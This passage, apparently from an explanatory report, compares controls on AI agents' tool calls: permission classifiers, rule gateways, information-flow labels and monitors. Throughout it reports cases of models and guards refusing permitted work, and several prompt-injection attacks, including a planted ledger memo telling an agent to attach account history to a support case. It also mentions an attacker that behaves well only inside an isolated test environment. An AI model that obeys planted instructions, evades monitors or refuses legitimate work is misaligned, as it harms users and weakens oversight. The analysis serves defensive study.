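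An outside test gave much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code ambiguous requests in which permitted and forbidden targets sat side by side. According to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of the paper, auto mode refused 27 of the 142 forbidden actions (19.0 per cent) and 22 of the 111 permitted ones (19.8 per cent), so on these requests it did no better than refusing actions at random.

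One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which never reached the classifier, according to besthub.dev. But among the 160 actions that reached it, auto mode missed 70.3 per cent of the forbidden ones and refused 31.9 per cent of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues designed their requests to be hard, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. They suggest, though, that the published rates won't hold where users give vague instructions.

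### Rule-based controls on ordinary work

Aegis, an open-source gateway (Yuan, Su and Zhao, *AEGIS*, 2026), searches the arguments of each tool call for 22 patterns associated with attacks and then applies written policies. In a test on 500 harmless calls, it refused six, or 1.2 per cent. All six were database queries with "OR" in their conditions, as there might be in a search for customers in Leeds or York. One of Aegis's patterns treats some uses of "OR" as a sign of SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query.

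If such errors were independent, a rate of 1.2 per cent would interrupt about 45 per cent of 50-action tasks. They clearly aren't independent here, because an agent that never writes these queries would get none of these refusals, while a reporting agent might be unable to do its job until an administrator added an exception.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to draft its policies and a solver to check them for gaps and conflicts before anyone deploys them. When an agent proposes a call, a model may extract facts, such as whether a recipient came from an untrusted source, but ordinary code makes the decision. Its tests, like those of Progent and AgentCap, count completed tasks, which shows how much refusals reduce task completion but not how many calls the control wrongly refused.

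On AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks often require agents to act on what they find along the way, ActGov's effect on task completion depended on the model. With no attacker present, an agent using Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7 per cent of tasks both with and without ActGov. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, completion fell from 76.7 to 60.0 per cent, a loss of ten tasks. On AgentDojo, completion fell for all four models, by 4 to 14 percentage points.

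These policies came from training examples in the same benchmark, plus human review. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policies to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the DeepSeek agent completed only 10 per cent of tasks. A company that copies its policies from one department to another could also find that its agents complete few tasks.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested the software of the same name on 20 scenarios, some permitted and some forbidden, and it decided all of them correctly. But they acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the score shows that the software does what its designers intended and gives little idea of how it would handle requests they hadn't thought of. Twenty scenarios is also a small sample. Even on independently written scenarios, a control that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would get a perfect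 score in about one test out of eight.

Ravindran and Deochake's tests with rules removed are more informative. Three versions of ToolGuardian, one using formal logic, one conventional code and one a language model, had each scored 20 out of 20. Without the explicit rules in its prompt, the language model scored 15, refusing four permitted requests and allowing one forbidden one. A simplified version of the conventional code scored 12. The facts about each tool were the same throughout, so most of the accuracy came from rules written with these cases in mind.

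Other research systems stop a great deal of legitimate work:

- *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) flagged at least one call in 40.8 per cent of harmless tasks. After a reasoning model reviewed the flags, the share was still 34.2 per cent.
- *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks in recorded runs but also raise an alarm on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.
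- *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration. With a small classifier active for every type of action, it blocked 18.

These rates can't be ranked against Anthropic's 0.4 per cent, because some count tasks or runs and others count individual calls.

### What happens after a false denial

After a denial, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it try something else. Anthropic argues that a false denial therefore leads to a single retry and that the agent usually finds an alternative. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person to step in, or ends the process if the agent is running without an interactive user.

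This works well for coding, where there are often several ways to do the same thing, but less well when only one action is correct. In 101 harmless episodes of the retail tests in *TACT-Bench*, about 8.1 per cent of the total, a checklist version of Policy-Guard never approved an authorised call, and 100 of those episodes failed. An invoice agent is more like the retail agent than the coding agent, because its only correct action is to pay the right supplier the right amount. For such tasks, the company needs someone who can overrule the control quickly.

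The rule-based Tool-Guard did better in the same tests. It blocked 7.1 per cent of the calls it checked, compared with 32.2 per cent for the Policy-Guard version. It blocked at least one call in only 2.6 per cent of harmless episodes, and in those episodes it eventually approved every authorised call. The tradeoff is that Tool-Guard can't detect violations that are evident only from the conversation.

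### Tests against deliberate attack

Attackers look for cases that a control gets wrong, so its error rate on ordinary work can't predict how well it will stop them. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that its designers, Yuan and colleagues, derived from known techniques. Even for other attacks of the same kind, that result is compatible with Aegis missing up to about 6 per cent. Yuan and colleagues warn that it may miss new variants.

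With ActGov, at most 0.7 per cent of attacks succeeded on AgentDyn and none did on AgentDojo. But most attacks failed even without it. Of the 280 AgentDyn attacks in the test set, about 24 succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-pro without ActGov and two succeeded with it. A company that faces attacks daily might accept ten unfinished tasks out of 60 for that reduction, but one that rarely faces them would lose far more work than it protects.

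The safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic never saw some of these attacks, so the improvement probably didn't come only from memorising examples.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because even without auto mode the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent. The test gives stronger evidence for the automatic review mode in OpenAI's Codex, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and the developer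 Simon Willison has asked for more independent confirmation.

Small classifiers built for another purpose can fail badly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, Meta's model for detecting harmful text. It flagged 85 per cent of a curated set of violations, with a false denial rate of 9 per cent, but only 54 per cent of AgentDojo's injections, with a false denial rate of 10 per cent. A request to change a bank account number contains no harmful language, so a detector of harmful language has little to detect. The classifier in *Parallax* instead treated ordinary file writes and emails as attacks, because it had been trained on the text of prompt injections.

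*AgentGuard* (2026) measured the trade-off between security and usefulness in one experiment. Claude Code handled 25.0 per cent of planted adversarial steps correctly on its own and 62.7 per cent with AgentGuard. With the guard, unnecessary refusals rose from zero to 58 in 300 cases, and the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 49.0 to 42.0 per cent.

### Wrong rules, missing context and wrong judgement

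Controls make mistakes for different reasons, and a change that fixes one kind may not fix another. The "OR" pattern in Aegis is a wrong rule that the software applied correctly, so the refusals will continue until someone changes it. Claude Code's rule that project edits need no check also failed in the test by Ji and colleagues, where every forbidden edit went through. Wrong rules are the easiest errors to repair once someone notices them, because one change corrects every similar case.

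A control may have a sound rule but lack the context it needs to apply it. For example, the command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but it does whatever the project's Makefile specifies. It may remove old build files in one project and the entire source code in another, and the control cannot tell which from the command alone.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Caper, their system that runs each command in an isolated environment, records its effects, and shows them to a model that decides whether to keep or undo them. They wrote 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless version that had the same request and command but different code inside the tool.

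| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

More conversation made the model more cautious, but it couldn't tell the twins apart, so it blocked more of both. Observed effects reduced both harm and false denials, which is the best evidence that an in-line control doesn't always have to trade one error for the other. However, the test was built around hidden code, which suits Caper, and it didn't include an attacker who could detect the isolated environment and behave well inside it. A company also can't run a payment or an email in isolation and undo it afterwards, because the effect takes place in somebody else's system.

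In the remaining cases, the control has the facts and an adequate rule but reaches the wrong conclusion. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits. The guard in *StepGuard* sometimes made the opposite mistake and blocked actions that users had authorised.

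The three views reduce different errors. Fixed limits prevent most wrong judgements at the moment of action, because code checks a payment against a list instead of interpreting what someone wants. But the company then depends on the people who wrote the list to get it right. A task template also supplies some of the missing context by specifying the job.

A model that judges each action is meant to handle missing context and situations that no rule anticipated. Beyond Zero prepares facts about people and documents for this purpose. But the model also makes wrong judgements of its own, and it can't use facts that nobody collects. Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier to keep out planted text, so if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't check whether the job's number came from a real search.

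Human approval can reduce wrong judgements on the few actions that a person reviews, if the approver understands the business and reads the request. For all other actions, the third view depends on narrow permissions, which remove the need for many decisions.

Extra context can also lead to harmless tools being rejected when the rules are crude. In a separate test of whether to admit tools at all, Ravindran and Deochake gave ToolGuardian source-code analysis in addition to observed behaviour. It caught one more malicious tool but rejected two of the eight harmless ones, when it had previously rejected none. One of the two was a terminal controller that legitimately needed powerful functions.

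### Response times

A rule engine can return a decision in milliseconds and a reasoning model in seconds. The figures below come from different systems and hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Kind of check | Response time | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine, as in Aegis | Median 8.3 milliseconds, and under 23.1 for 99% of calls | Database reads and other frequent calls |
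| Small classifier | Usually between a rule engine and a large model, depending on size and hardware | Scoring content for a rule, or selecting calls for a slower check |
| Large model, as in Caper | Median 3.2 seconds, and under 6.4 for 95% of decisions | Payments, deletions and external messages |
| Person | Minutes to hours | Large payments and new contracts |

If an agent makes 1,000 database reads one after another, a rule engine as fast as Aegis would add about eight seconds in total. A model as slow as Caper's would add 53 minutes, which is too long for routine reads. A rule should therefore check those reads, using facts prepared in advance, such as the table's sensitivity and the customer on the open case. A slower check is worthwhile only for the rare read of very sensitive data, because the company can't undo a disclosure.

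A three-second delay hardly matters for a payment, because the money may not move until that evening and a mistake would do far more harm than the wait. A fast rule should still run first, to reject a supplier who isn't on the list without paying for a model call.

Anthropic's system checks every call with a quick stage and uses slower reasoning only for the calls that stage flags. The quick stage flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls, so more than nine in ten finish without the slower reasoning. Better evidence can also save time. The slowest 5 per cent of decisions by Caper's model took more than 11.4 seconds without the report of effects, compared with 6.4 seconds with it. The isolated run added about half a second for an allowed command.

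Zhang and colleagues describe ActGov's enforcement as fast, but their results include no response times. ActGov may need a model to extract facts before its rules can run, so a company shouldn't assume it is as fast as Aegis.

### Do people switch imprecise controls off?

Administrators face pressure to loosen controls because they hear mostly about the refusals that were wrong. A false denial brings a complaint the same day from someone whose work has stopped, while a violation that the control prevents goes unnoticed and one that it misses may stay hidden for months. The quickest response is to loosen the rule that caused the latest complaint, often by more than the complaint requires.

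Besides the 62 per cent of Claude Code users who had switched off some or all prompts, many had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had such a rule by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5 per cent of users allowed any command and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, though it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Someone who is tired of approving Python scripts may not realise that a rule for Python permits almost anything, since a script can delete files or send them elsewhere.

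Users rejected only 3 per cent of the prompts. If their answers were right, the prompts had a precision of about 3 per cent, close to the 2 per cent for the control in the million-action example. But how often people are interrupted probably matters more to them than what share of the interruptions were justified. The prompts stopped people constantly, while a control with a false denial rate of 0.4 per cent stops one legitimate action in 250, so people may keep using it even though its precision is similar.

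The evidence so far concerns prompts that a person must answer. Anthropic hasn't reported how many users leave auto mode after a false denial. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, but the vendor chose that default, so it doesn't show how many users stay in auto mode. While auto mode is on, Anthropic ignores the broadest rules so that shortcuts users set up earlier don't disable the classifier. This makes the control harder to loosen by accident, though users can still switch to another mode.

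These numbers support only part of the claim that imprecise control amounts to no control. ActGov's policies on unfamiliar work blocked so much that any company would remove them, and many users responded to permission prompts by setting rules that allow nearly everything. But the control in the million-action example, with a precision of 2 per cent, still stops 83 of 100 forbidden actions each day while it stays on. Whether a company keeps it on depends on how many tasks it interrupts and whether the agents can recover. The 17 violations it misses each day might be tolerable if they are untidy edits, but not if they are payments. For payments, narrower limits would be safer than a slightly better judge.

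A company can estimate the false denial rate fairly well from ten thousand actions in a log-only trial, which AWS's gateway allows. But if 100 in every million actions are violations, that log would contain only about one, too few to estimate the missed violation rate. To measure that rate, the company has to plant forbidden actions, including some as plausible as the subscription renewal.

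## Can checks on single actions govern a sequence?

False denials and missed violations are errors about single actions. A control could make neither error and still let an agent cause a disclosure the company forbids, because some harms come only from a combination of permitted actions.

Suppose an agent that prepares customer meetings is allowed to read confidential account records so it can brief the account manager, and to email people outside the company so it can agree a time with the customer. If it reads one customer's negotiated discount and then mentions it in an email to another customer, separate checks on the read and the email will correctly find that each is permitted. The sequence is harmful because the email's text came from the confidential record, and neither check has that information.

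Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job. To forbid only the combination, a control needs some memory of what the agent has already done.

### Limits that no single call breaches

Small amounts can add up in the same way. The invoice agent may pay at most $5,000 at a time, so a dishonest supplier who wants $24,000 can submit five invoices for $4,800 each. Reads add up too. A support agent that opens one customer's file per case is doing its job, but after 20,000 files it has read much of the customer database without making a bulk request.

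A running total can catch this. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the payments already made in some period and $L$ is the limit for that period, the control allows a further payment $x$ only if

$$x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \le L$$

Deciding which actions to add up together is harder. If the company starts a new agent run for every invoice, a total that restarts with each task only ever covers one invoice. A total for each employee can miss calls that a second agent makes under its own service account, because the employee's identity can get lost between systems.

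A daily limit can also fail because of timing. Suppose an agent has issued $400 in refunds against a $500 daily limit when two requests for $100 arrive at the same moment. The system may check both requests before it updates the total, and so approve both. To prevent this, it has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. A limit that resets every night also still lets a thief take $500 a day, or $125,000 over 250 working days.

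### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor limited to observing a program's steps and halting the program before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens during a run. Firewalls and reference monitors are monitors of this kind, and a gateway that refuses an agent's tool calls works in much the same way.

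A safety property meets three conditions: each run passes or fails independently of other runs, no later step can repair a violation, and every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. A spending limit meets all three, but a rule that every payment must eventually have a receipt does not, because a missing receipt may still arrive later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. A deadline would let the monitor declare one, but halting the agent at that point still wouldn't produce the receipt.

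The ban on sending after reading is also a safety property. Schneider draws it as an automaton with two states, which looks like this for the agent:

```
   any action except                       any action except
   a confidential read                     an external send
        +----+                                  +----+
        |    v                                  |    v
 --> ( NOTHING READ ) --confidential read--> ( HAS READ )
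```

The monitor starts in the left state, where the agent may send messages to anyone. The first confidential read moves it to the right state, which has no arrow for external sends, so the monitor blocks them. No arrow leads back to the left state, so external sends stay blocked. The rule needs one bit of memory. Basin (2012), who refined Schneider's setting, notes that history-based access-control policies generally fall into this enforceable class.

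But this rule is stricter than the company needs. The company wants to keep confidential information from outsiders, yet the automaton also refuses a message that only confirms the time of a meeting. Schneider's argument shows that no monitor of this kind can refuse exactly the messages that leak, because whether information flows depends on what the agent would have done if the record had been different.

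Suppose the agent reads whether a merger is going ahead and then writes to a supplier, "Let's meet on Tuesday." If it would have written that either way, the message reveals nothing about the merger. But if it would have proposed Thursday had the merger been off, anyone who knows the pattern can infer from "Tuesday" that the merger is going ahead. The agent takes the same steps in both cases, so a monitor that has only those steps can't tell whether the message leaks the information.

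In symbols, a halting monitor can enforce a policy $P$ on a set of possible runs $\Pi$ only if the policy has the form

$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat{P}(\sigma)$$

where $\hat{P}$ is a test on one run. Information flow compares runs with each other, so it doesn't have this form. Schneider points out that monitors which claim to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule that implies it. The stricter rule also stops some harmless runs, so better software can reduce these false denials but can't remove them all without letting some leaks through.

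A model that judges each action has the same limitation if its only evidence is the run. It can catch obvious leaks, such as a discount figure in an email. Beyond Zero's slower check covers a longer stretch of activity, but it still doesn't show what the agent would have written if the record had been different. A control could run the agent again with the record blanked out and compare the two emails. That goes beyond monitoring, and the comparison would be hard to interpret because language models often word the same message differently.

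### The Trust Ratchet

The Trust Ratchet in Silverlock's design resembles a larger version of the two-state automaton. The company declares in advance which events matter and which capabilities each one removes, rather than banning every send after every read. The agent's set of capabilities can only shrink during the task.

His example is a finance team's nightly reconciliation agent. It fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance channel. For certain exceptions it can also contact the processor's support desk.

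1. When the task starts, its capability ceiling contains the report, the two ledgers, the support operation and the summary, and nothing else.
2. The agent requests the report. The policy classifies the report as protected, so the harness holds the response where the model can't read it.
3. The task moves from a state called Baseline to one called Restricted. The agent loses access to the processor and its support desk, but keeps the ledgers and the summary.
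4. The harness stops any work that began under the old state, and the network closes the affected connections. Every enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new state.
5. After the last confirmation, the harness releases the report to the model, and the agent reads the ledgers.
6. A memo in one ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the harness refuses because the operation is no longer available. The network separately refuses a direct connection to the same destination.

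The order matters because an agent may have several calls under way at once. If the model received the report half a second before the restrictions took effect, it could send the data out in that half-second.

This makes every protected read wait for the slowest enforcement point. If one of them doesn't answer, the response stays blocked. When the classification depends on the content, the harness must also hold back the whole response until classification finishes. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will refuse harmless work as well as harmful.

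His own example has a problem of this kind that he doesn't discuss. The support operation is for exceptions, but the agent would presumably find most of them by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then the ratchet has removed the operation. A newly authorised task could contact the support desk, but the data it receives must keep a classification at least as strict as the original. The new task would therefore start in the restricted state too, unless an authorised step lowered the classification first. A finance team may well want a person to take that step, but then the agent can't handle these exceptions by itself.

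Even after the ratchet triggers, data can still leave through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, an output format that is too permissive, or a path that neither the harness nor the network covers. A confidential record that nobody has classified as protected won't trigger the ratchet. Silverlock gives no measurements, so a company would need its own trial to find out how much useful work the ratchet blocks.

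### Labels that follow the data

After an agent reads protected data, the ratchet restricts all its later actions, including those that don't use the data. Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, applied this older idea to agents. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

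In FIDES, each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people who may read it. When a model writes something from several inputs, the result is untrusted if any input was. Its permitted readers $R$ are the people who may read every input:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Chloe may read a forecast, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Chloe may receive a summary of both. Before each call, ordinary code checks the labels that record these permissions. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL uses similar labels to record which sources influenced a value and which components may read it.

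On its own, this would make an agent nearly useless after it read its first outside email, because everything it wrote from then on would count as untrusted. Both systems therefore keep untrusted text away from the main model, which receives only a name for the text, such as `email_1`. The main model can pass that name to a tool or to a second, quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools.

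CaMeL and FIDES differ when the agent needs the content to decide its next step, as with the to-do list in Progent's example. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. A FIDES agent may open the email, but its context then counts as untrusted and the policies restrict what it can do next.

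The policies that Kolluri and colleagues use allow an outgoing message if every recipient may read the data, or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. This stops a planted instruction from making the agent leak data. But if the agent has read only trusted internal records, it can still email the discount to the wrong customer by mistake. To prevent that, the company would have to require the check on recipients every time.

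### Protection and lost usefulness

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, agents using GPT-4o completed 8 per cent more tasks under FIDES than under a basic planner, and agents using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed 16 per cent more. However, Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier results in which deterministic defences of this kind reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent compared with unprotected agents.

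Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because it treats every blocked action as a failure, while the unprotected agent can take any action without asking anyone. In practice, many companies would require a person to approve the unprotected agent's consequential actions. The researchers therefore count how many approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. Basic label checks reduced that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without any loss of completed tasks.

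The paper's own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the agent information about the policies so that it can plan around them. Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. The agent can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten jobs separately.

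These tests ran without attackers and assumed that a person would approve the actions. Real reviewers miss things, including dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Mistakes are more serious when the person is endorsing the email, because any planted instruction they overlook then counts as trusted, and the agent can act on it without further approval.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes ELBA, which lets the model that reads untrusted text keep using tools, within limits set by the labels on what it has read. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with policies enforced, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks, whether or not the policies were enforced. The test therefore supports the design of both systems but gives no evidence that the label checks added protection.

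### Label creep

Labels tend to accumulate, a problem called label creep. If an agent reads one confidential record and keeps it in memory, everything it writes afterwards may carry the confidential label, even the time of a meeting. This leads to false denials, where a check blocks an action it should allow.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a company can reduce the usefulness lost to these controls by arranging its agents differently. The simulated agents use no language models and pass labelled data to each other during tasks of 20 tool calls. As a stand-in for lost usefulness, they measured the share of calls that introduced or ran under a high-sensitivity label, though a real policy would refuse only some of those calls.

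Arrangements with more direct connections did better. When all messages passed through a central coordinator, it picked up labels and spread them. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout. Dividing the work among more agents helped, and so could giving the sensitive tools to a few of them. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. No arrangement eliminated the loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to remove labels (declassification).

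Another approach is to attach fewer labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and keeps only their labels. It removed significantly more label creep than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and under a policy like that of FIDES it let through none of 34 attack calls. But the estimate can be wrong. Sightline kept the labels of almost all attack-related inputs, but not all of them, so it offers a weaker guarantee than a rule that never drops a label.

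Strict rules can also miss flows. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own system, NeuroTaint, on cases where data influenced the agent's decisions indirectly, as the merger record influenced the choice of Tuesday. FIDES missed 23 of 40 such cases and NeuroTaint missed three. In 140 cases where nothing flowed, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But in 14 cases whose sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and FIDES raised nine. These results need independent confirmation because NeuroTaint's developers ran the comparison.

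Some of the difficulty arises because a language model processes its context as one stream of text that may mix several sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that deciding which parts to label separately is an unsolved problem. The paper recommends adding labels on top of least-privilege access control. That would mean first limiting the meeting agent to the record of the customer it is about to meet, so that it has no other customer's discount to leak.

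### Permissions that combine across agents

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising agents. One is aggregation bounds, or limits on combined actions. They say existing mechanisms particularly fail to meet this requirement, and they name it and enforcement while an agent runs as the field's main unresolved gap. Their review covers work up to mid-2026, so it doesn't include the latest label systems.

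The problem grows when several agents' permissions combine. One agent may be able to read confidential records but not send email, while another can send email but not read the records. Neither agent breaks a rule that considers it alone. But if the first agent writes notes to a folder that the second reads, the two can email confidential information, which neither could do alone.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such combinations before the agents start work. He draws an arrow from agent $U$ to agent $V$ if $U$ can write something that $V$ reads, or if they can message each other directly, provided their permissions also span enough of the company. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything it may do itself, plus everything that any agent it can reach along the arrows may do:

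$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions assigned to $V$, and every agent counts as reachable from itself. This is deliberately pessimistic, since being able to send a message to an agent doesn't mean being able to command it.

In one of Parisel's examples, a requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue. A deciding agent reads that evidence and approves releases, which the requesting agent can then use. Each permission looks ordinary, but the requesting agent can influence the decision on its own request. His method flags the pair as "decision manipulation".

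To measure how widely two permissions are spread, he treats the company as a tree of divisions and departments. If $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, the distance between them is

$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With $F = 1.75$, the distance between a sensitive resource in Finance and one in Engineering is about 0.219, which is also the threshold he chooses for drawing an arrow. The distance between two resources in different parts of Finance is about 0.055.

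The method can therefore miss the most familiar conflict. It flags the requesting and deciding agents only because the deciding agent also reads a policy document in Engineering. If both worked entirely within Finance, the requester could influence the decision in the same way, but their permissions would fall below the threshold. So would those of the purchasing agents that raise and approve an order. A lower threshold would catch these pairs, but it would also flag many more harmless ones. Parisel's example is constructed, and he doesn't test the method on a real company's permissions.

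His analysis runs at design time and doesn't stop any action. It can show a company which pairs of agents need a gate between them, but an in-line control has to provide it. For the folder of notes, the gate could be a rule that the emailing agent may not read anything written by an agent with access to confidential records, or a label that stays on the notes.

### One agent, several users

A shared agent can leak information even if it never contacts an outsider. Silverlock describes an agent that serves a team including Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read. When Bob asks about the discussion, an answer based on the summary gives him information the company meant to withhold.

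Every access in this example can be valid. The agent read the source on Alice's behalf, and Bob has permission to ask it questions. The leak happens because information stays in the agent's context, or in a stored answer, beyond the permission the agent used to obtain it. Saving answers for reuse makes this worse, since an answer prepared for Alice may go to Bob without anyone checking the source again.

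The company could give each person a separate copy of the agent, with its own memory. This is safe if the copies are kept separate, but then no copy can connect what different members of the team know. Or the company could limit the agent to documents that everyone in the group may read, which in a large group may leave very little. If each of 20 people could read a random 90 per cent of the documents, only about 12 per cent would be open to all 20. Real permissions overlap more, but one new member with narrow rights can still reduce the documents the agent can use for everyone.

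Silverlock, whose company sells access controls, suggests labelling each retrieved item and saved answer, then comparing the labels with the requester's rights before the data enters the model's context and again before the answer leaves. He isn't comfortable saying anyone can build this end to end today.

Another possibility is to tell the model who may see which information and let it decide what to disclose. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 models. In one scenario, the model controls access to a resource such as a salary database, which an HR director may query but an engineer may not. Simulated users try to get around the rules, for instance by claiming authority they don't have. The model is scored separately on withholding information from unauthorised users and on helping authorised ones.

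GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for helpfulness, so it protected the data partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 77.3 for privacy and 97.5 for helpfulness. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored fairly well on both, at 98.1 and 92.9. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a test with a single question would overstate how well it protects data in a long-running team channel. Yang and colleagues conclude that leaks under this kind of pressure call for authorisation checks outside the model.

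### Leaving out what the recipient shouldn't know

Even with a single user, an agent often has to use part of what it has read and withhold the rest. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CI-Work* with 125 simulated office tasks. In each one, an agent searches a user's emails, chats and documents, then writes to a recipient. It normally finds four items the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't receive, such as someone's performance review or the lowest price the company would accept in a negotiation. The benchmark is based on contextual integrity, the idea that whether sharing is appropriate depends on who is telling whom, about what, and under which expectations.

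The recipients were managers, subordinates, peers, people in other parts of the organisation and outsiders, with 25 tasks for each group. A model labelled which items appeared in the final message, and its labels matched those of human judges 83 to 91 per cent of the time. The table shows four of the nine models.

| Model | Sensitive items disclosed | Tasks with at least one disclosure | Needed items conveyed |
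|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the fewest sensitive items but left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more of the needed items also tended to disclose more sensitive ones. Agents were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues and disclosed more to managers than to subordinates. These models are now old, so current ones may score differently.

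In these tasks, ordinary requests from users who were not attackers could still lead to more disclosures. When a user listed the relevant sources for GPT-5 without filtering out sensitive ones, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled. A prompt instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced that share from 27.8 to 21.3 per cent, but the share of needed items it conveyed also fell, from 93 to 81 per cent.

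The stricter controls would also work poorly for these tasks. If the agent's sources all counted as confidential, the two-state automaton would block every message to an outsider, even though the task is to send one. Labels would block a message if the model had read both kinds of item together, because the message would carry the restrictions of both. The company could avoid this by removing anything the recipient may not read before the model reads it. That works for a salary file with an access list, but not for a colleague's complaint in a chat that the recipient may also open, or for a meeting transcript that contains both the agreed price and the lowest price the company would have accepted.
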